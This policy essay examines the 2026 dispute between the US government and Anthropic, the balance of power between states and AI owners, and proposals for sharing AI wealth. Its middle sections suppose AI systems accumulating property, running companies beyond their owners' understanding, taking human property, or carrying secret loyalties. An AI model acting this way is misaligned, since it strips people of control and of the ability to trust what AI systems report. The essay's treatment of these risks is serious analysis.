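On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and shut it out of government work. He might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge later observed that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

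Anthropic refused. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her in late March, and the administration appealed, according to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April the appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation. It gave more weight to the department's control over military technology during an active conflict than to one company's finances. The two courts then reached opposite results:

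| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law in question | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's systems and contracts lawful |

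The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that the company could neither see how the department used its models nor technically enforce the contract. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model. He worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both judges could be right, since a company that can't access a model after delivery can still decide how to train the next one.

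Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. One democratic argument for his view is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

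The Department of War had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and it can still bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

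### Which side had the power?

The government was able to end Anthropic's federal business within days, but this cost the company little. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales in late 2026. The company completed its record share offering in November while the Washington designation was in force.

The ban on contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the department, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google. If the ban had stood and the department had enforced it literally, those companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost the computers it runs on. The government's greatest leverage came from Anthropic's dependence on other companies, so it would have much less leverage over an owner with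 its own chips, data centres and power plants.

The government depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the department kept negotiating with the company after banning it. By August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. It was able to ban Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers willing to accept its terms.

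The dispute suggests that in 2026 the state was stronger than any single AI company, although the courts limited how far it could go. This is some evidence that the state could also tax such a company. But the companies would together resist a tax on the whole industry, and the government would have no willing supplier to turn to.

The government asked for much less from the industry as a whole. On 29 September, four days after the ruling in Washington, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Congress could make the same promises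 compulsory, but the accord shows that a government with considerable power over AI companies may choose not to use it.

### The state as owner

Outsiders need a state that can control AI's owners and that also uses its power on their behalf. Anthropic's two restrictions covered tools that could make a government less dependent on its people. A government could use mass surveillance to identify protesters, and autonomous weapons to fire on them without relying on soldiers who might refuse. The department asked only for lawful uses and may have had no plans for either. But if the government had won completely, Americans would have had to rely on the law alone to prevent those uses.

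A government that took over the AI companies would receive their income directly, as a rentier state does from oil. The profits could pay for everyone's pensions, but officials would control the wealth, the AI and the army. At present a company can take the government to court, and the government can investigate a company. Nationalisation would remove these checks unless parliaments and courts created others. If one leader personally controlled the AI systems, that leader would be the independent owner, even if the law said the public owned them.

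The danger would be greater if one country's economy became far larger than all the others. The United States earns about a quarter of the world's income, while no company earns even 1 per cent, so a country is much closer to being able to do without everyone else. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, Davidson (2025) asks whether a country that leads in AI could become dominant without conquering anyone.

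If growth is steady, a head start alone does not let a country keep increasing its share of world income. Suppose one country earns 25 and the rest of the world earns 75. If that country doubles its income twice before anyone else begins to grow, it will earn 100, or 57 per cent of the total. If everyone then grows at the same rate, its share stays at 57 per cent.

The outcome changes if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, as Davidson worries it might. AI might cause this, because a larger economy can run more AI researchers, who find ways to make it grow faster. Suppose an economy's continuous growth rate is proportional to its size, so that it is 10 per cent a year at size 1 and 20 per cent at size 2. If one country starts at size 2 and its rival at size 1, the first will be six times as large as the second after four years. A real economy could not speed up like this for long,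 but it might do so for long enough to leave the others far behind.

Other countries could prevent this by copying the leader's technology, buying its machines, or withholding supplies it needs. American developers, for example, still rely on Taiwanese processors and Dutch chip-making machines. If the leader replaced these suppliers, it would be almost immune to sanctions, and foreign governments could do little to influence how it treated its own people or anyone else's.

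### Would the owners keep control?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that legal ownership would protect even the owners. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy held most of the capital in almost every society and ran its politics. It seemed perfectly placed to own the factories and railways too, but within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force in the countries that industrialised.

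Millidge thinks the landowners lost out partly because most of the growth came from new firms that often needed little outside money. Human investors could fall behind in the same way if AI systems could own property and start companies. Even if people captured 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round of investment, they would hold 37 per cent of the total after 100 rounds. If they captured half, they would hold less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

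This calculation doesn't apply if AI systems own nothing, and Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI that acts independently of people. It is harder to avoid his point that shareholders have limited control over a company because they usually know much less about it than its managers do. If AI systems ran the company, they would work faster than any owner could follow, and the owner might have to rely on reports written by the same systems. The owner could then be legally in charge of the company without controlling it in practice.

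Although British landowners had dominated Parliament for centuries, it raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. But in those years the British state needed millions of workers and soldiers, and by 1949 nearly every adult could vote.

Some writers think AI systems would leave human property alone. Guive Assadi, interviewed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), proposes letting AI systems own property. They would then have a reason to respect human property, because taking it could disrupt the capital markets they relied on. People could live on their investments even if AI systems didn't need their work.

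But legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's. The United States took most of its land from Native Americans in the same century that it built some of the world's largest capital markets, and investors kept buying. AI systems might likewise see no threat to themselves if humans' property were taken. And even if Assadi is right, property law would protect people only to the extent that they owned something.

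## Which proposals would leave the public with a share or with leverage?

Property law would do little for most people now, because they own hardly any of the companies that build AI. Politicians, economists and AI executives have proposed many remedies. Some would pay people an income, which a later government could cut. Others would make the public a part-owner of the companies, so that stopping the payments would require taking the public's property. The rest try to preserve people's leverage, either by giving them something to withhold or by keeping any one owner from becoming too powerful to bargain with.

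### Basic income

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month each would cost $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that no country has permanently introduced a basic income. The usual objection is that people would work less. In an American trial cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), payments of this size reduced labour-force participation by two to four percentage points, a drop that would hardly matter if machines could do the work.

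Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 policy essay that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains (quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He has also floated a levy of about 3 per cent on revenue from AI models.

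Such a levy would raise very little at present. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales were running at about $117 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, so a 3 per cent levy would raise $3.5 billion, or $10 for each American. Even taking every dollar of those sales would provide only about $340 per person a year. AI could finance a basic income only after the industry had grown enormously, and by then its owners might be much harder to tax.

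The payment would also have to keep up with the economy. A basic income of $12,000 a year is about 13 per cent of American output per person today. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, a fixed payment would fall to 0.3 per cent of output per person after 20 years, and recipients would struggle to compete with owners for land. *Redistributive Policies* therefore suggests tying the payment to income from capital, but predicts that owners would lobby to make it grow more slowly.

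### The windfall clause

A company can also promise in advance to share its profits if they become enormous. Researchers at Oxford proposed this "windfall clause" in 2020, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes it in a survey of ways to share the gains from AI. Suppose a developer promises a fifth of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. That threshold is several times what any company earns now, so the promise costs nothing to make. If the developer later earned $3.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, or $50 for each person in the world.

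Unlike revenue from a national tax, this money could go to people in any country. But the company would have to pay just when it had become rich enough to resist. OpenAI has given up a similar commitment. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above that to its parent charity. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the charity a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The charity may do well out of the exchange, but OpenAI made the change before the cap had reduced any investor's returns.

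### What to tax as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax as AI takes over people's work. Modern states rely mainly on taxing wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood argue that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue if wages shrink, because people who live on profits or benefits still buy things.

A steady consumption tax also discourages investment less than a tax on profits does. Suppose an investment grows by 50 per cent. If a tax takes 20 per cent of whatever people spend, $100 buys $80 worth of goods now, or $120 worth if its owner invests it first. The reward for waiting is still 50 per cent, whereas a 20 per cent tax on the profit would cut it to 40 per cent. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want governments to distinguish AI services that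 people consume from AI that businesses use in production.

Their second stage begins when AI systems produce most economic value and use up a growing share of it. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and governments might have to tax the accumulation of resources itself. Korinek and Lockwood are describing autonomous AI systems, but a human owner who reinvests nearly everything creates the same problem. Someone who earns $100 billion and spends $1 billion would pay $200 million in consumption tax, or 0.2 per cent of their income.

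Economists don't agree that governments should tax AI more than other capital. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI competes with office workers, who earn more than manual workers, and so narrows the pay gap between the two groups. The best policy in this model is to tax ordinary machines and subsidise AI, but that can reverse once office workers are the ones at a disadvantage.

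Several American proposals would tax tokens, the units in which developers sell AI. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on every token, and Mallory McMorrow made a token tax part of her 2026 Senate campaign in Michigan. Gabriel Weinberg of the search engine DuckDuckGo would add 10 per cent to the price of tokens and reserve the money for displaced workers.

Wossnig summarises Dave Friedman's objections to Cuban's plan. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could cut their tax by making each token longer. The price of a token has also been falling about 200-fold a year. A $1 tax on a million tokens that cost $10 is 10 per cent of the price. A year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price.

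A percentage surcharge like Weinberg's avoids this problem but may not raise much. In rich countries, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. Suppose AI that costs $3,000 a year replaces a worker who cost $60,000. The government loses $20,000 in tax and gets $300 back from the surcharge. A 21 per cent tax on the employer's $57,000 saving would bring in about $12,000 if the employer kept the saving as profit and declared it at home.

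### The income that most taxes miss

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so much of the profit from AI goes to foreign owners. Wossnig simulates an economy like Britain's that imports AI from the United States or China. The foreign developer charges far more than its service costs to provide, an excess that economists call a rent. This rent leaves the country as a licence fee, which ordinary corporate tax misses, as in the earlier example of a French subsidiary.

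The model tracks every payment between households, firms, a government and a foreign sector. Firms gradually automate both physical and office work. By the end, the rent equals about 13 per cent of the country's annual output.

| Policy | Yearly revenue, as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
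| 10% levy on AI sales in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and sales levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because owners can't move the robots abroad, but competition has left little profit in owning them. The levy on AI sales works much better. It applies to sales to local customers, so the developer can't avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

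Foreign ownership is high in these results because the developer uses its rent to buy up the country's businesses. This depends on Wossnig's assumption that the developer can spend the rent only on local assets. If the developer spends it all on the country's goods instead, foreign ownership falls to zero, but output ends up at least a quarter lower. Wossnig also chose the size of the rent instead of estimating it. The ranking of the taxes stays the same for larger and smaller rents, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

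Tax avoidance also weakens the results, because revenue from the full set of taxes drops from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output if the developer can easily book its income in a tax haven. The United States regards taxes on digital sales as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada repealed its tax, and India dropped a similar one. A country that imports AI could also support competing open-weight models, which would shrink the rent without provoking retaliation but would leave nothing to tax.

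In the United States, by contrast, the rent stays in the country, so a tax on wealthy residents can reach it. Wossnig therefore recommends wealth taxes and competition policy for countries that own the AI, and levies on sales or licence fees for those that import it.

Unlike Wossnig, *Redistributive Policies* predicts that AI software will become so abundant that nearly all income goes to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on. A tax on tokens would then collect less and less, while a tax on the machines would keep raising revenue. Which forecast is right depends on whether a few developers can keep others from matching their models. In 2025 the gap between closed and open-weight models was only a few months, which favours the forecast in *Redistributive Policies*. A government that doesn't want to rely on either forecast could own shares, since a shareholder in Google gains whether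 the profit comes from its chips or its models.

### Sanders's fund and Altman's 5 per cent

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50 per cent stake in the country's largest AI companies. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns. His office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion and said that a 5 per cent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

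Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting a government stake for months, according to Fortune (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that by July Altman was suggesting that each leading developer give 5 per cent of its shares. The government would pay nothing for them, according to The Next Web (2026).

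The table shows what each plan would pay if the fund spent 4 per cent of its value a year, which is more cautious than Sanders's 5 per cent.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | For each of 340 million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders: half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| Altman: 5% of companies worth $16 trillion | $800 billion | $32 billion | $94 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $63 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |

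Sanders's estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. At that value, a 5 per cent stake in them would pay $82 a person. The last row matters because Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign in July of joining Altman's plan.

Nobody could live on any of these payments. But if AI companies became ten times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay $8,200 a person, or $33,000 for a family of four. The fund would work like insurance, paying little while most people still had jobs and much more if AI companies took over most of the economy. Citizens also couldn't lose their stake by selling it.

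The promised payments would have to come from company dividends, because the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Anthropic was worth at least $1.4 trillion when it listed in November. Paying all its shareholders a dividend of 5 per cent of that value would cost $70 billion a year, more than its sales of about $67 billion. The fund could start with smaller payments, but the first $1,000 cheques would probably arrive years later than Sanders suggests.

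Analysts quoted by The Center Square think the bill would push AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. The bill would still tax a company that moved but kept its American managers or most of its shareholders. It would have less effect on companies founded abroad. A start-up would lose half its shares when its AI sales rose from $199 million to $200 million, which would give it a strong reason to stop growing or split in two.

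Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then. President Trump also likes the general idea but favours voluntary stakes. His administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies, including about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026).

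### Money or control?

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they do. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Officials might hesitate to delay a dangerous model if that would reduce everyone's dividend. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics of OpenAI's April paper went further and called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

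Wilkins and Tucker think it matters more whether the public will get a say in what AI companies do. Altman's 5 per cent would give it very little say. Sanders's fund would have half the votes in each company, enough to block many decisions but not to win a vote without help from other shareholders. A seven-member commission would cast those votes, and it would have to consider workers' welfare, public safety and competition as well as the fund's finances.

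The president would nominate the commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. One party could hold up to four of the seven seats, enough for a majority. A president whose party controlled the Senate could therefore gain great influence over every leading AI company at once. Sanders's plan would take power from the founders but risks concentrating it in a state owner, a danger that the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic made easier to imagine.

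### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenue to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and politicians can't spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution. The fund paid each eligible Alaskan $1,000 in 2025 and held over $89 billion in 2026.

The dividend itself has much weaker protection. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, halved it from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could, because the dividend was ordinary spending that the legislature had to approve each year. Five per cent of $89 billion would be about $6,000 for each resident. Alaskans still own the fund, but most of what it pays out now goes to running the state.

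Norway's government generally spends up to about 3 per cent of its oil fund each year on public services, rather than paying citizens directly. The fund held well over $2 trillion in August 2026, more than $390,000 for each citizen, so 3 per cent comes to nearly $12,000 a person. Norway built the fund over three decades by owning part of the oil industry and by taxing oil profits at up to 78 per cent, a rate it could charge because companies couldn't move the oil fields elsewhere.

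The Norwegian fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, including the large American technology firms, which shows how a country without a leading AI developer can still own part of the industry. But a 5 per cent stake in companies worth $14 trillion would cost India $700 billion, around a sixth of its yearly output. At a 4 per cent payout, the stake would pay each Indian about $19 a year.

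### Competition, open models and the safety objection

Competition law can stop AI companies from merging, buying failed competitors' assets or holding large stakes in one another. Amazon and Google, for example, together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic when it went public. Competition lowers prices, but that does little for people who have no money. It may help the state more, because the state can stand up to a company more easily when it has other suppliers, as it did with Anthropic.

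Open-weight models would give people access that no company could cancel, because anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published it. China's leading laboratories already publish their strongest models, and a venture capitalist cited by Wossnig estimated that about four in five start-ups using open-weight models build on a Chinese one. But Vincent, Prewitt and Li point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) that openness may not spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from an open one.

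The strongest objection to publishing a model is also that nobody can take it back. Users can remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer can't cut off someone who is using it to break into hospital computers or design a virus. Anthropic could restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview only because it hadn't published the model. The models that would most help outsiders keep up with the owners are also likely to be the most dangerous to publish.

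Supporters of open models reply that concentrated control is dangerous too, and that defenders need good models as much as attackers do. One compromise is to publish a model only after companies have had several months to fix the software flaws it can find. That would help much less against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating software. Public ownership mostly avoids this trade-off, because a citizen can own part of Anthropic and vote for the politicians who supervise it without being able to run its Mythos model at home.

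Public compute would give people somewhere to run open models. In 2025, the European Union announced €20 billion for up to five very large data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the earlier figure of $425,000 for an eight-chip server, matching OpenAI's computing power would cost about $90 billion, and the chips would need replacing every few years. A government with a public data centre would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC, but it could decide who uses the computers.

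### Withholding data

AI developers still need things that people write, film and measure, and Vincent and colleagues want the people who produce this data to bargain over it together. A journalist who refuses to let a developer train on one article has no leverage, because another newspaper will have covered the same story. If most of a country's journalists let one organisation negotiate for them, it could demand payment or restrict how developers used their work. Competition law may treat such an organisation as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for an explicit exemption.

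Authors have already won money by acting together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle their lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal, so the authors had leverage because Anthropic had pirated their books, not because they had a right to refuse to let it train on them.

Vincent and colleagues believe that developers will keep needing fresh, reliable information from people, and that people will provide better data if they share in the gains. This is plausible while AI companies serve human customers. But a closed automated economy could collect most of the data it needed from its own sensors, laboratories and factories, so a strike by human writers would achieve little.

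### Which measures would last?

| Proposal | If owners no longer needed public consent | People in other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic income | Could end with one budget | Covered only if their own government can pay |
| Taxes on AI, capital or consumption | Last only while the state can enforce them | Their governments can tax local sales |
| Windfall clause | Depends on owners keeping their word | Could receive a share |
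| Public fund | Lasts while courts protect its shares | Excluded, unless their country buys shares |
| Open-weight models | Existing copies remain but become outdated | Covered if they have compute |
| Public compute | Works until the chips wear out | Covered if their government can buy chips |
| Bargaining over data | Fails once owners need no human data | Can join |
| Competition law | Needs a state that can break up companies | Benefit mainly from lower prices |

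None of these measures would protect the public from owners who could defeat the state. Shares in a public fund would be worthless if no court could enforce them, and even a public data centre needs someone to defend it. The measures are more useful for preventing owners from becoming that powerful. Some rules are meant to do this directly, such as limits on how many votes a founder can hold, or audits that check military AI for secret loyalties.

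People outside the United States have the weakest position under nearly every proposal. Sanders's bill would pay only people in America, and if its $7 trillion fund belonged to everyone in the world, a 4 per cent payout would be $35 a year each. Other governments can tax AI sales, and they have more leverage if they act together, because the United States can threaten one country with tariffs more easily than fifty.

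Each of these proposals would work better if adopted early. In Wossnig's simulations, the longer a government waits to introduce a wealth tax, the higher inequality ends up, and each further delay increases it by more than the last. AI companies also need a lot from the public now, including land, grid connections and permits, and a government could ask for shares in return. Intel gave the federal government a 10 per cent stake in exchange for grants, and by July 2026 that stake was worth five times what the government had paid.

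*Redistributive Policies* describes a more ambitious plan by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries would agree to limit how many robots and how much compute companies could build. Companies would have to buy permits at auction before building anything, and governments would share the proceeds among their citizens. Companies could build only in special zones that governments could monitor. The plan would need unusual cooperation between rival countries, but it relies on the state when the state is strongest, because refusing a permit for a robot factory is much easier than seizing the factory once its robots can defend it.
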